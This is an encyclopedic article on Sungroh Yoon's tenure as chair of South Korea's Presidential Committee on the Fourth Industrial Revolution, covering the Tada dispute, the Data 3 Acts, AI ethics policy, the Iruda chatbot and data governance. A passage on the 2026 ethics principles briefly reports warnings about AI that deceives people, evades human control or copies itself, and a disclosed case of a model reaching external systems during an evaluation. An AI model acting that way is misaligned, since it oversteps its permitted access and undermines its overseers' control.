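# Sungroh Yoon as chair of South Korea's Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution

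## The committee and Yoon's appointment in 2020

The Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution was a South Korean government body that deliberated on technology policy and coordinated it across ministries from 2017 to 2022. "Fourth industrial revolution" is the Korean government's label for the economic and social change that artificial intelligence (AI), data and networks bring. Sungroh Yoon, a Seoul National University professor who works on AI and big data, became the committee's chair in February 2020. English-language sources also spell his name Yoon Sung-ro and Yoon Seong-ro. President Yoon Suk-yeol, whose government abolished the committee, is a different person.

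### Origins and powers

The term "Fourth Industrial Revolution" came to South Korea from the World Economic Forum, which made it the theme of its annual meeting in January 2016. Two months later AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, though most Koreans had expected Lee to win. Japan Science and Technology Agency's *South Korea's Science and Technology* (2024) attributes the public's sudden interest to that match, and by the 2017 presidential election the candidates were using the phrase in their pledges. After Moon Jae-in won, his government issued a presidential decree for the committee in August 2017 and launched it that October under the president's direct control, with Moon promising a "people-centered" revolution, according to Korea Information Society's *"Fourth Industrial Revolution" fever in Korea* (2017).

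Moon wanted the committee to help the government respond to the coming changes, to discuss the strategies and policies needed, and to coordinate the work of different ministries. At least 20 private members sat on it, along with the heads of four ministries: science and ICT; trade, industry and energy; small businesses and startups; and employment and labour. The first chair was Chang Byung-gyu, who founded the company behind the video game PUBG. Chang led the committee through its first two terms, until February 2020.

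The committee could deliberate on a plan, approve it at a plenary meeting (a numbered meeting of the full committee) and recommend a course to the government, but ministries still drafted the policies and carried them out. The committee also did not control the budget. In the research budget process that the Japan Science and Technology Agency describes, ministries send their requests to the science and finance ministries, a separate presidential council on science and technology deliberates on how to divide the money, and the National Assembly approves the result. The committee has no role in that process. Its influence over a reluctant ministry seems to have rested on its closeness to the president and on persuasion.

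The same agency also lists several bodies whose work overlapped with the committee's, including an economic ministers' council and a bioscience committee, and concludes that South Korea had no real command centre for science and technology. Still, it credits the committee with producing a good deal, including a national AI research strategy, a smart city strategy and a set of recommendations to the government in 2019.

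### The hackathon and the Data 3 Acts

The committee had its own procedure for disputes over regulation, a structured negotiation that it called a hackathon. The committee chose a contested rule, brought the interested parties together with the responsible ministries, and looked for a position that all of them could accept. An agreement changed the law only if a ministry then rewrote its rules or the National Assembly passed a bill.

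The committee said its achievement was helping to build social consensus for the Data 3 Acts, which amended the Personal Information Protection Act, the Credit Information Act and the Network Act. Different ministries had been responsible for these data and privacy laws, so companies faced duplicate rules for the same data. The government's side submitted the draft amendments in November 2018, and they became law in January 2020, a month before Yoon took over.

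The most important change was a new legal category, pseudonymised data, which is personal data altered so that it cannot identify someone without additional information. It falls between ordinary personal data, for which a company needs specific consent in advance, and anonymised data, which anyone may use freely because no one can restore the identities. A company may use pseudonymised data without consent for statistics (including commercial ones), research (including industrial research) and record-keeping in the public interest.

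Removing names and other direct identifiers is not always enough to pseudonymise a record. The Japan Science and Technology Agency gives the example of a bank record with the name and date of birth deleted and the phone number encoded. The record still shows that the customer is a member of the National Assembly who lives in the Seoul neighbourhood of Cheongdam-dong with a spouse and two daughters. Very few people fit that description, so the occupation has to be removed too. Two companies that want to combine their pseudonymised records must by law use a specialist organisation designated by the government.

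The amendments moved the overlapping privacy rules into the Personal Information Protection Act and put supervision under one commission. They increased the penalties for misuse, with fines of up to 3% of a company's sales. They also gave people a right to have their credit data transferred. This right is the basis of MyData, a scheme that lets people have their personal data sent to themselves or to a service they choose. A customer makes the request in an app, the bank or card company sends the data to the app's operator, and the customer sees accounts from several institutions in one place.

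### A second role as the national AI committee

On 28 October 2019 Moon told a developers' conference that the government would produce a national AI strategy by the end of the year. The *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Government of the Republic of Korea, 2019) followed in December. It set out 100 tasks under nine strategies, from AI chips to vocational training, and scheduled ethical standards for 2020. It also called for the existing committee to become a government-wide AI committee.

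The strategy gave the committee four tasks in this role: to build a system for ministries to work together on AI; to support the follow-up plans and periodically inspect and evaluate their progress; to monitor the resources ministries had for carrying out the plans; and to lead public discussion, for example by holding hackathons on the regulation of particular industries.

The committee's remit was now wider, though not obviously stronger. The 100 tasks went into the ministries' own annual plans for 2020, and the main ministries were to present their strategies at separate meetings chaired by the president. The committee would monitor the work, for which the ministries would answer to the president.

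### The choice of Yoon

Moon chose Yoon, a researcher, to succeed Chang, who had come from business. According to Nordtalks' *Sungroh Yoon*, Yoon earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford University for work on unsupervised machine learning, in which a program looks for patterns in unlabelled data, and then worked as a senior engineer at Intel. At Seoul National University, Yoon joined the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering and published on AI and big data. By early 2020, Yoon was also planning director of the university's AI institute and a vice dean of engineering.

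The presidential office announced Yoon's appointment on 13 February 2020. Ryu reports in *Professor Yoon Sung-ro of Seoul National University Appointed as Chair* that the office's spokesperson, Kang Min-seok, called Yoon a leading authority on AI and big data with long experience of joint work between companies, universities and research institutes. Kang expected Yoon to communicate closely with ministries, companies and universities, and to advance new industries and regulatory reform. The committee had achieved less on regulation than in its other areas of work.

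Yoon's first term ran from 14 February 2020 to 13 February 2021. He remained chair after that, by then alongside the prime minister, as Koo reported in *Launch of the 4th Industrial Revolution Committee 4th Term*.

### The first press conference and the Tada dispute

Yoon met the press in Seoul on 19 February, five days into the job, and spoke mainly about regulation. He compared innovation to a locomotive that nobody can build if the rules for passengers come first, and added, "When performing CPR, one does not worry about broken ribs." Bu's *Yoon Sung-ro "Committed to Regulatory Innovation... Tada Needs Coexistence with Existing Industries"* also lists some practical plans. A new regulatory improvement team would visit companies to hear about their difficulties, and private members would look for rules to change in their own fields. The committee would concentrate on AI that year and aim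 to make it as accessible as the internet.

When reporters told Yoon that critics found the committee "nominal and ineffective", he answered that it would improve by working closely with the government, particularly the president's digital innovation secretary and the Ministry of Science and ICT. The answer was realistic, because the committee depended on persuasion, but it also conceded much of the criticism.

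But the main question that day was Tada, because a Seoul court had ruled on it that morning. Tada was an app that sent customers an 11-seat van with a driver. VCNC had run it since October 2018, using vans from its parent company, the car-sharing firm Socar. South Korean law barred rental companies from supplying drivers, except with vans of 11 to 15 seats, and Tada relied on this exception. Taxi drivers complained to prosecutors that Tada was an unlicensed taxi service, and in October 2019 prosecutors indicted Socar's chief executive, Lee Jae-woong, and VCNC's chief executive, Park Jae-wook.

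Like taxi drivers, seven other mobility companies, including Kakao Mobility, opposed Tada's model. They urged the National Assembly to pass a bill that would stop it, according to Lee's *7 Mobility Platform Companies Urge National Assembly to Pass Tada Ban Law*. They argued that they had prepared their businesses based on government policy and might not survive if the bill failed. The dispute therefore also divided the new firms, since some had planned for the coming rules rather than the existing ones Tada relied on.

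The court acquitted both executives. Cho and Song reported in *Tada, Not Guilty... "Legal Service" in First Trial* that the judge found that each ride had a valid lease contract, so Tada was renting out vans rather than running taxis, and that a conviction would stretch the criminal law too far. According to Aju Daily, the court also suggested that the industry and its regulators should look for "constructive solutions". The committee's hackathon was meant for more or less that kind of negotiation.

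Yoon was careful about Tada, calling it "an innovative technology" that had tried to find a place within the existing system. But Yoon said it had to coexist with the established industry, and that the government's efforts would matter in resolving the conflict. In Bu's account, Yoon proposed no terms and no forum for settling them.

On 6 March, 16 days after the acquittal, the National Assembly passed the bill with 168 votes from the 185 members present. It allowed such vans to be rented with drivers only for tourism, with a six-hour minimum and conditions on pick-up and return at airports and seaports, Reuters reported. That ruled out ordinary rides across town. The bill also allowed app-based transport businesses to operate under licence, but Tada's operator said it could not predict how many licences the transport ministry would grant or how large a contribution it would demand, and investors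 had pulled back, according to Asia Economy. The van service, Tada Basic, stopped on 11 April 2020.

The criminal case went on for three more years. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals on 1 June 2023, but the service stayed banned because the law had changed in the meantime. Daum's *Korea's Tada Basic service remains banned despite court's non-guilty verdict* (2023) blames the law on legislators' wish for taxi drivers' votes before the April 2020 general election, and links it to later shortages of taxis at night. Park Yong-jin, a member of the Assembly who had voted for the law, publicly regretted the vote.

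It would be unfair to blame Yoon for much of this, since he had been chair for three weeks when the Assembly voted. The dispute had developed during Chang's time as chair, as Chang acknowledged. Bu reported in *Former 4th Industrial Revolution Committee Chairman Jang Byung-kyu* that Chang apologised for not preventing the outcome and, speaking as a citizen, expressed regret that the country had stopped a service people had freely chosen over cheaper taxis.

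### The third term and the April 2020 plan

Yoon's first colleagues were the members of the committee's third term, a term being the period that one set of private members served. Of the 26 members, 20 were private and six sat by virtue of their government posts. The private members were 45 years old on average, and Bu notes in *4th Industrial Revolution Committee 3rd Term Launches* that they included more women and more AI specialists than before. The newcomers included Oh Hye-yeon of the technology university KAIST, Park Myung-soon of SK Telecom, and Lee Dong-gyu, a vice president of Kakao Mobility, which had lobbied for the Tada bill. Bu's list of affiliations does not include Tada's operator.

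On 28 April 2020 the full committee held its 15th plenary meeting and approved an operating plan for the term. The plan began with an assessment of the first two terms. The committee took credit for the consensus behind the Data 3 Acts, but admitted that it had done little to change government policy in substance and had failed to lead the discussion on sensitive issues such as Tada, whose Basic service had stopped running 17 days before the meeting.

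Several of the remedies dealt with timing. The committee had been issuing recommendations once a year and would now issue them two or three times a year, as needed. It would also coordinate with ministries so that they drafted their policies after a recommendation came out. Bu's *4th Committee Strengthens Government Policy Recommendation Function, Reflecting on "Tada Issue" Response* describes this as a way to make the advice effective. It was probably the most useful idea in the plan, because a committee that cannot instruct ministries has its best chance of influencing them before they draft a policy. As the national AI committee, it would also hold a plenary meeting every quarter to track AI policy across the government.

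The plan also called for two special committees. One, on digital healthcare, would promote the use of medical data under patients' own control. The other would support building smart cities in South Korea and exporting them. Smart City Korea's *Smart City Special Committee under the 4th Industrial Revolution Committee* dates a committee with much the same job to November 2017, with 23 private experts and six government members. A data ombudsman and a research group would help the government implement the Data 3 Acts. The hackathon would get its own department and work more closely with ministries, starting with the choice of topic.

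COVID-19 shaped the rest of the committee's plan. The pandemic had exposed gaps in digital services in healthcare, education and welfare, and the committee undertook to recommend regulatory changes in the fields that were furthest behind. A task force would work on remote learning. The plan also listed misinformation and invasions of privacy as harms of the digital shift that needed a policy response. Yoon presented the crisis as an opportunity for online education, remote medical care and other contact-free services, and said the committee would gather expert opinion in these areas to promote regulatory reform.

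Yoon had an early chance to use the new approach a month later, over the Data 3 Acts. The amendments had passed, but much depended on the enforcement decree, the detailed rules that the government writes under a statute. A controversy had broken out over whether the decree would obstruct the uses of data that the law was supposed to allow. At a meeting with the information and communications sector on 28 May, Yoon promised to pass on the views of people in the field to the government so that the reform kept to its original purpose. Yoon also said the committee would hold a hackathon if necessary, according to Cho, in *Controversy Over Obstructive Enforcement Decree... 4th Committee Chair*. The February remarks on Tada had included no such offer.

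## AI ethics and trustworthy AI, 2020 to 2021

The 2019 national AI strategy had scheduled ethical standards for 2020. The Ministry of Science and ICT began work on them that April, two months after Yoon became chair. By May 2021 the government had produced ethics guidelines, a programme of legal reforms and a strategy for trustworthy AI. Ministries wrote all three, and the committee played a different role in each.

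### The 2020 ethics guidelines

The ministry drafted the guidelines through an AI ethics research group, together with the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a policy institute. They consulted specialists in AI, ethics and law from universities, companies and civic groups, and published a draft on 27 November 2020. Jo's *Ministry of Science and ICT Unveils 'Human-Centered' National AI Ethics Guidelines* lists the remaining steps as a public hearing on 7 December, email comments until 15 December, and then a committee review before the text became final. The ministry and the institute announced the finished guidelines at the committee's plenary meeting on 23 December.

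The committee therefore became involved late, with eight days between the last comments and the meeting. The final version has the same three principles and ten requirements as the November draft, in the same order, though the hearing or the committee's review may have changed the wording beneath them. The OECD's *Human-Centered National Guidelines for AI Ethics* lists the ministry as the responsible body.

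The guidelines make "humanity" the highest value and derive three principles from it, according to Han's *Government Establishes 'AI Ethics Guidelines' Outlining AI Development and Utilization Directions*. Human dignity means that AI must not harm people's lives or mental and physical health. The public good of society means that AI should be accessible to vulnerable groups and improve general welfare. The purposiveness of technology means that AI should remain a tool for human life and that people should develop it ethically.

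Ten requirements apply these principles to every stage of development and use: human rights, privacy, diversity, non-infringement, publicness, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety and transparency. Some are fairly definite, such as non-infringement, which rules out using AI to harm people directly, and safety, which requires that users can control a system when it makes errors. Others needed more work before a developer could apply them. The joint ministries' *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략(안)* (2021), the trustworthy AI strategy published the following May, gave sample questions for developers to ask themselves. The transparency question was whether they could explain a system's results to its users. The accountability question was whether they had recorded where the training data came from, so that an auditor could trace the system's development.

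The guidelines had no legal force. Their stated aim was to encourage self-regulation without constraining research or burdening companies. At a seminar in early 2021, the ministry likewise sought to keep ethical issues from hindering a still-growing technology and industry, according to Asia Economy's *Seeking Human-Centered AI*. Consumer advocates wanted more. The Consumers Union of Korea's bill of rights for the age of AI, published in November 2020, included compensation or other relief for people harmed by AI, which has no heading among the ten requirements.

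The main follow-up was a checklist that people and companies could use to assess their own compliance. KISDI presented a draft in November 2021 and then spent two months gathering public opinion on it. The World Bank's *Harnessing trustworthy artificial intelligence* praises South Korea as an emerging leader in the field and recommends its approach to other countries. But it mostly shows that the policies and consultations existed, not that companies changed their products.

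### The roadmap of 30 legal reforms

On 24 December 2020, the day after the plenary meeting, the government finalised a roadmap of 30 changes to laws and regulations on AI. Koo's *Accelerating AI Legislation Reforms* reports that a legal reform group under the science ministry and the National Information Society Agency had prepared the roadmap. The ministry and the Office for Government Policy Coordination agreed the changes with the other ministries and finalised them at a meeting chaired by the prime minister, according to Han's *Legislation to Establish AI Explanation Rights and Algorithm Transparency*.

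Son Seung-hyun, the head of the committee's support group, later listed the roadmap among the committee's achievements in a presentation on 6 May 2021, which Cha covered in *4th Industrial Revolution Committee, '4 Years of Moon Jae-in Government'*. Son credited the work to the "inter-ministerial AI committee", apparently meaning the committee in its second role as the national AI committee. Han and Koo name ministries, an agency and outside experts as the roadmap's makers. The two accounts are compatible, since that second role included coordinating the ministries on AI, but Son's list, as Cha reports it, does not identify anything that the committee wrote or changed.

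The most important reform for the public concerned automated decisions. The Credit Information Act already let people ask for an explanation of an automated credit assessment and object to the result. The government planned to add similar rights to the Personal Information Protection Act in the first half of 2021, and it published a proposal on 6 January. The proposal would have let people refuse a decision, object to it or ask for an explanation if it had legal effect or seriously affected their life, body, mind or property. It covered only decisions that relied solely on automated processing, so a company might have avoided it by having an employee approve each result.

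The government was more cautious about the algorithms that companies use to recommend products and set prices. Kang Do-hyun, an AI policy official at the science ministry, said the ministry would start with voluntary guidelines for companies. Other ministries would legislate if they thought it necessary, and the Fair Trade Commission was already preparing a bill.

The joint ministries later counted 18 tasks that promoted AI and 12 that dealt with its harms. The first group included changing copyright law so that developers could analyse data and train AI on it. The second included writing the ethics guidelines, which the science ministry had announced the day before. The government gave itself until 2023 to review how the Civil Act and the Criminal Act should deal with damage, injuries or crimes caused by AI, and planned to examine whether AI should have legal personality.

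In March 2021 the science ministry and the agency launched a second reform group of 30 experts to help ministries turn the tasks into legislation and to look for new tasks.

### The Iruda chatbot

In December 2020, the same month as the ethics guidelines, the startup Scatter Lab launched Iruda (also spelled Lee Luda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. It quickly attracted hundreds of thousands of users. Its replies came from a database of real messages written by women in their twenties. Cha reported in *The Task Left by the 'Iruda Incident'* that Scatter Lab had collected conversations from KakaoTalk, South Korea's leading messaging app, without users' proper consent.

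Scatter Lab's chatbot made hateful remarks about sexual minorities and disclosed personal information, and some users drew it into sexual conversations. The company withdrew it after about a month. In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined the company and ordered it to make changes.

The ruling was an early test of the research exemption for pseudonymised data in the Data 3 Acts. The commission decided that Scatter Lab could not rely on the exemption because the company had not done enough to pseudonymise the conversations, and because sending people's whole sentences to strangers through a chatbot was not scientific research.

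The case was awkward for a policy built on self-regulation, because the ethics guidelines already covered privacy and bias, but the regulator needed a privacy statute with penalties to act against the company. The joint ministries noted that the problem had arisen even at Scatter Lab, a startup that had raised 5 billion won from SoftBank, and argued that small companies would struggle to write and follow ethical rules without help.

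### The trustworthy AI strategy

The science ministry presented the trustworthy AI strategy at the committee's 22nd plenary meeting on 13 May 2021. Science minister Choi Ki-young said the chatbot had left society with many challenges, and promised standards clear enough to prevent confusion among companies and harm to the public. The strategy had three parts and ten tasks, which the government would carry out in stages until 2025.

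| Strategy | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Make it easier to build trustworthy AI | Guidebook, testing and certification; a support platform for companies; research on explainability, fairness and robustness |
| Make AI safer to use | Standards for training data; rules for high-risk AI; social impact assessments; four legal reforms from the 2020 roadmap |
| Spread awareness of AI ethics | Ethics education; checklists; a forum and an online platform for public debate |

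A company with a new product would first follow a guidebook of legal, ethical and technical requirements. The company or a third party would then test the product against those requirements, and an industry association could certify the result. The amount of testing would depend on the risk. In the joint ministries' example, all five safety checks would apply to a self-driving car, but only one, keeping abnormal data out of the training, would apply to a chatbot. The ministries classed the chatbot as low-risk four months after Iruda's withdrawal.

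Certification would be voluntary and would begin with products such as chatbots and smart speakers. To encourage companies to take part, the ministries considered giving certified products priority in public purchasing. They would only study whether the government itself should certify AI in fields such as medicine and transport.

The ministries proposed one firm duty for high-risk AI, to tell users about it before a service began. The strategy includes only a medium- to long-term review of users' rights to refuse the service, ask for an explanation and object to the result, although Cha reported that users would have these rights once notified. The government was also slow to use its existing power under the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which allowed the science minister to set technical standards that companies would have to meet where a technology affected people's lives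 and safety. The ministry had held these standards back because of the state of the industry, and now planned to write them in 2022.

Civic groups considered this approach too weak. In the month the strategy came out, 120 of them issued a joint declaration calling on the government and the National Assembly to pass laws protecting human rights, safety and democracy from the effects of AI.

The government set aside 45 billion won over 2022 to 2026 for research on explainability, which means giving the grounds for an AI decision in a form people can understand. Researchers would build a tool to add explanations to existing systems designed without them. An AI insurance adjuster, for instance, would write an accident report explaining why it divided the blame as it did. Another 20 billion won over the same years would pay for work on fairness, including a recruitment system that could find and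 correct its own bias when an employer changed its hiring criteria. Existing projects on explainability and fairness had budgets of about 18.7 billion and 5 billion won, respectively.

A third programme, on robustness, was still in planning and had no budget. It would protect AI against inputs designed to deceive it. In the ministries' example, an image classifier identified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence, but adding a little noise made it identify the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

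The government also set three targets for 2025: fifth place in the world for responsible use of AI, tenth for a trustworthy society and third for cyber safety. In 2020, the consultancy Oxford Insights had ranked South Korea 21st of 34 countries for responsible use, although it ranked the country seventh in the world for its government's overall readiness for AI. There is no clear evidence that South Korea met any of the three targets. The Center for AI and Digital Policy put it in the top tier of an index of AI and democratic values for 2022, but that is a different measure, taken three years before the deadline.

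The strategy's implementation plan assigned the work to the science ministry, four public institutes and agencies, and industry associations, in consultation with other ministries and the private sector. It assigned no task to the committee.

### Yoon on AI's benefits and risks

Yoon's reported remarks in this period were mainly about adopting AI. On 27 November 2020, the day the ministry published its draft guidelines, the committee held an online global policy conference to mark one year of the national AI strategy. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and the committee intended to use the discussions in its recommendations to the government, according to Jo's *One Year of AI National Strategy, Discussing AI Response Strategies* (2020).

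At the conference, Yoon talked with the ambassadors of Colombia, France and the Netherlands, and concluded that South Korea should appoint a national chief data officer and bring AI into the industries where it was already competitive. He also said that all citizens needed to feel the achievements of the fourth industrial revolution. The conference's best-known statement on risk came from the futurist Jason Schenker, who said that government must balance the benefits and risks of data and technology (Jo, *AI Will Determine the Fate of Nations*, 2020).

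Yoon was similarly optimistic at the forum on 6 May 2021 where Son presented the committee's achievements. He said the past four years had strengthened an AI and data "digital ecosystem", and called for a faster move to a data-driven economy. A week later, the ministry presented a strategy prompted partly by Iruda.

The programme of the 2021 global policy conference gave more room to the subject, with a session on AI policies for coexistence with humans and a keynote by Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice president of the European Commission. Koo wrote beforehand, in *4th Industrial Revolution Committee to Host '4th Industrial Revolution Global Policy Conference'* (2021), that Yoon would discuss the fourth industrial revolution's effects on society and the most urgent problems with the heads of three public institutes. The committee under Yoon considered risk, as its April 2020 operating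 plan shows, but the ministries made the detailed proposals on it.

### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, passed the National Assembly on 26 December 2024 and took effect in January 2026 (OECD). Several ideas from 2020 and 2021 reappear in it. According to the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), the act includes duties to ensure transparency (Article 31) and safety (Article 32). For "high-impact" AI, a category comparable to the strategy's high-risk AI, it sets out a procedure for confirming whether a system qualifies, responsibilities for the businesses concerned, and impact assessments (Articles 33 to 35). It also provides for administrative fines, which the 2020 guidelines could not impose.

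The act keeps the voluntary side of the earlier policy too. It supports testing and certification of AI's safety and trustworthiness (Article 30), allows companies and other private bodies to set up their own ethics committees (Article 28), and includes national ethics principles (Article 27). It also establishes a presidential council on AI strategy.

The resemblance is not evidence that the committee caused the law, because similar provisions could have reached the final act by other routes. The European Union proposed its own AI Act in April 2021, with special rules for high-risk systems, and South Korea's ministries discussed that proposal at length in the strategy they presented three weeks later. Members of the National Assembly also studied it, and from 2021 they introduced several competing bills. Some called only for developers to make an effort, while others imposed specific duties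 and penalties.

### The 2026 ethics principles

The government replaced the 2020 guidelines in August 2026 under Article 27 of the new law, so this time the ethics document had a statutory basis. The science ministry and KISDI again led the drafting, but the committee no longer existed to review the text. A meeting of science and technology ministers approved it in writing, according to *대한민국 정부가 공개한 '인공지능 윤리원칙'* (2026), an article from PyTorchKR, a Korean community of AI developers. The document is dated 21 August, and the ministry announced it on 24 August.

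The ministry had published a first draft in May and received 116 written comments. In response it made accountability a separate principle, as Choi Hyo-gyeong reported in *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점* (2026). This restored an element of the 2020 guidelines. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, said the country needed a minimum standard that everyone could accept, even with a binding law, and that the standard should change with the times.

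The new text keeps human dignity and the common good as values but replaces the purposiveness of technology with the sustainability of humanity. Seven principles replace the ten requirements: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. For each principle, the joint ministries' *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026) lists what suppliers, users, and government and society should do. Accountability now includes prompt, practical relief for people whom AI harms, an issue the Consumers Union raised in 2020.

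The 2020 guidelines asked that users be able to take control when a system went wrong. The 2026 principles also ask suppliers to keep AI within its permitted access to other systems, and warn of AI that might deceive people, evade human control or copy itself. PyTorchKR points to a footnote in the government's background material about a developer's disclosure that a model had reached external systems during an evaluation.

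Like their predecessor, the principles are voluntary, and their text states that they have no legal force. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI and data policy at Gachon University, told The Korea Times that "there are no sanctions for not following them" (*Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, 2026). An industry official told the newspaper that companies already had to do most of these things, so the practical effect would be small. Kim reported in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 초안 공개…업계 "권리 보호·기업 지침 보강해야"* (2026) that when the ministry discussed the draft in public on 14 August, civil society groups asked for protection of basic rights and procedures for redress, while companies wanted practical guidance. The government plans to follow up with case-based guidance, teaching materials and self-assessment checklists, much as it did in 2021.

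## The committee takes charge of data policy in 2021

The committee had mostly reviewed ministries' policies on AI ethics, but it took a larger part in data policy. In February 2021 the government made the committee the "control tower" for national data policy, and the prime minister joined Yoon as co-chair. Four of the five plenary meetings from then until October dealt with data.

### One body over data policy

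Several public bodies already handled parts of data policy. The Personal Information Protection Commission supervised privacy, the Ministry of the Interior and Safety was setting up a committee on the use of data in administration, and another committee worked on opening public data. From 2020, South Korea also debated whether to create a single data agency.

Yoon and Kwon (2021) explain in *Analysis of the Global Data Law & Policy and its Implications* why an agency might not have worked. (The first author is Yoon Sang-pil of Korea University, not the committee's chair.) The most useful data often combines records from different fields, so policy on it involves several ministries. A single agency or ministry would struggle to make the others share their data or use compatible systems, and would also need companies to cooperate.

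In January 2021 the government promised to set up a joint public-private control tower within the month, as part of a plan to spend 9.9 trillion won that year on data, networks and AI (Jo, 2021, *D.N.A Economic Structure Advancement with 9.9 Trillion Won*). It then decided to expand the existing committee, and Prime Minister Chung Sye-kyun (also spelled Jung) chaired the first meeting under the new system on 17 February.

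The committee's main gain was access to ministers. The prime minister, now its co-chair, supervises the ministries on the president's behalf and could press them to act. When Chung's successor, Kim Boo-kyum, chaired the plenary meeting that June, five ministers attended, along with the heads of the financial and privacy regulators and four vice ministers.

The change did not give the committee a budget to distribute. Yoon and Kwon contrast this arrangement with the United States, where the bodies that coordinate federal data policy are part of the Office of Management and Budget, which has power over spending. They wanted South Korea to go further, with either a data committee directly under the president or a digital innovation office in the president's secretariat.

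Yoon, as private co-chair, represented companies and outside experts. He still chaired some plenary meetings, including the one in October 2021, but he had no authority over any ministry. His remarks in February show how much he depended on the ministries' cooperation. He said that among the project's tasks there was "hardly any that a single ministry can solve alone", and he hoped that the tasks would not be a one-time effort. Yoon also argued that the next five years would be decisive. South Korea, unlike in the past, was starting almost level with the advanced countries, and its future would depend on how it used data and AI, according to Cha in *Jung Sye-kyun*.

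By July, according to Yoon, private and government members were meeting every month to agree on specific tasks, and the committee then checked whether each ministry had carried them out. This was more than the committee had done in its first two terms, though the prime minister had more power than Yoon over ministries that fell behind.

The committee's control of data policy was insecure from the start because a bill for a general data law had been before the National Assembly since December 2020. The Cabinet approved the resulting act for promulgation in October 2021. The science ministry announced that the act would take effect the following April and provide for a separate National Data Policy Committee.

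### The Data Special Committee and the fourth term

A new Data Special Committee, set up on 5 February 2021, handled most of the detailed work. It had 50 members, 26 from the private sector and 24 from government and public bodies. Its five subcommittees covered general questions, the production and opening of data, data distribution and trade, data protection and use, and MyData. Private members proposed tasks and discussed them with officials. The special committee collected further opinions before sending the tasks to a plenary meeting for approval.

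Five legal experts, one from each subcommittee, formed a task force under Ko Hak-su, a law professor at Seoul National University. Cha's *4th Industrial Revolution Committee Launches Data Opening and Utilization Legal System* describes the task force's job as finding the legal provisions that kept data closed, such as confidentiality rules and limits on the purposes for which an agency could use its records. The task force was to compare foreign practice, consult ministries and companies, and propose changes. Its first subjects included court rulings and business registration numbers, because companies had long asked for both.

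The full committee began its fourth term on 7 May with 34 members: the two co-chairs, 19 private members and 13 from government. The third term had started with 26 members, only six of them from government. The new membership shifted the balance markedly towards the ministries, despite the committee's stated principle of private leadership, but it also included more of the people who had to carry out the committee's decisions.

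Among private members, the share from industry rose from 50% to 55% and the share aged 34 or younger rose from 5% to 15%, according to Koo. Only Park Myung-soon, Oh Hye-yeon and Hwang Sun-ja stayed on from the third term. The committee also brought in members of its special committees to connect their work with the plenary meetings. Yoon promised that the committee would tackle data and AI problems left unsolved in earlier terms.

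### The Korea Data 119 Project

At the meeting on 17 February, the committee approved the Korea Data 119 Project, which set the direction of national data policy. It consisted of 11 long-term tasks and nine services that the public could expect sooner.

| Part of the project | Contents |
|---|---|
| Tasks on supplying and trading data | Open core data that agencies had withheld; raise quality to the level users want; use specialist companies and support data purchases; link data platforms and stimulate exchanges |
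| Tasks on government and rules | Reform the national data management system; redesign government work around data; introduce new systems for using data early; respond to risks in advance |
| Tasks in particular fields | Data-based disaster management; a COVID-19 "time capsule"; integrated water management data |
| Services | Health record app; automatic medical insurance claims; use of order histories to improve personal spending; detection of counterfeit goods; uninterrupted meal support for children; AI-based learning support; AI Hunminjeongeum, named after the text that introduced the Korean alphabet; the K-Image Project; smart ports |

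Chung said companies should lead the data economy and the government should only build the institutions they needed, but much of the project was about the government's own data. He set the principle that agencies should open all public data, and promised to release the most requested tax, health and education data by the end of the year, as Son (2021) reported in *Jung Sye-kyun "Opening Public Data"*.

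The government had been opening data quickly for years. Asia Economy's *Launch of 4th Strategic Committee* (2020) reports that a different committee had discussed a target of 49,000 items for 2020, up from 21,000 in 2019. But the number of items released was a poor measure of success. Yoon and Kwon found that agencies released what suited them as suppliers without finding out what people wanted, and sometimes opened data indiscriminately to meet a policy target. The project's emphasis on quality and on withheld core data was a sensible response.

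The project also called for chief data officers, who oversee how an organisation collects, manages, analyses and uses its data. Yoon had argued for a national chief data officer in November 2020. The government planned to introduce the role government-wide by April 2021 and later extend it to individual agencies, cities and provinces. The plan relied on an act on data-based administration that had taken effect in December 2020. Yoon and Kwon explain that the act requires officials to base decisions on objective data instead of intuition or experience. By July the committee expected the data officers in each institution to organise training, but it is unclear whether anyone had taken up the national post Yoon wanted.

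Pseudonymised data was a harder problem. The Data 3 Acts had allowed companies to use it without consent since August 2020, but Chung acknowledged in February that "many uncertainties" remained. He promised examples of safe pseudonymisation, support for the technology and clearer rules on legal liability. On 27 April the Data Special Committee heard that companies had made very little use of the permission in eight months, according to Cha in *4th Committee Holds 2nd Data Special Committee Meeting*.

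Yoon and Kwon list several likely reasons. Companies did not know exactly which uses the law covered or how much they had to remove from a record, and the official guidance left questions unanswered. The specialist organisations that combined two companies' data also had to approve the release of the result. The committee later proposed that data platforms seek this specialist status, and planned consulting in 2021 and pilot projects in 2022. That might have made it easier to arrange combinations of data, but companies unsure about their legal liability would still have had reason to wait.

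The health record app was a simpler project, because it let people look up their own records on a phone. The Ministry of Health and Welfare created it with three public bodies: the National Health Insurance Service, the Health Insurance Review and Assessment Service (which reviews medical claims), and the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency.

Officials demonstrated the app at the February meeting and planned to release it that month. It evidently launched, since Kim Tae-hoon, a private member of the committee, said in June that more than a million people were using pilot services of this kind. Cha's *Steps Toward the 'World's First'... Korea's MyData Takes Flight* shows that Kim's figure also included users of a service that gathered the documents for a bank loan, so the app itself had fewer users.

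### Privacy consent and MyData

The February meeting also covered two agreements from the committee's ninth hackathon, its procedure for negotiating disputed rules. One concerned the consent that companies must obtain before collecting personal data. The participants thought South Korean practice relied too much on such consent.

Their agreement had three parts. Companies would make consent forms easier to understand by adding labels for complicated items, such as how long they kept the data, and a rating of excellent, average or insufficient displayed like a traffic light. They would no longer need consent for data essential to a contract with the customer. In return, the authorities would review privacy policies and check whether companies followed them, on their own initiative or at the request of a consumer group. The agreement's value to customers depended on how often the authorities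 carried out these reviews.

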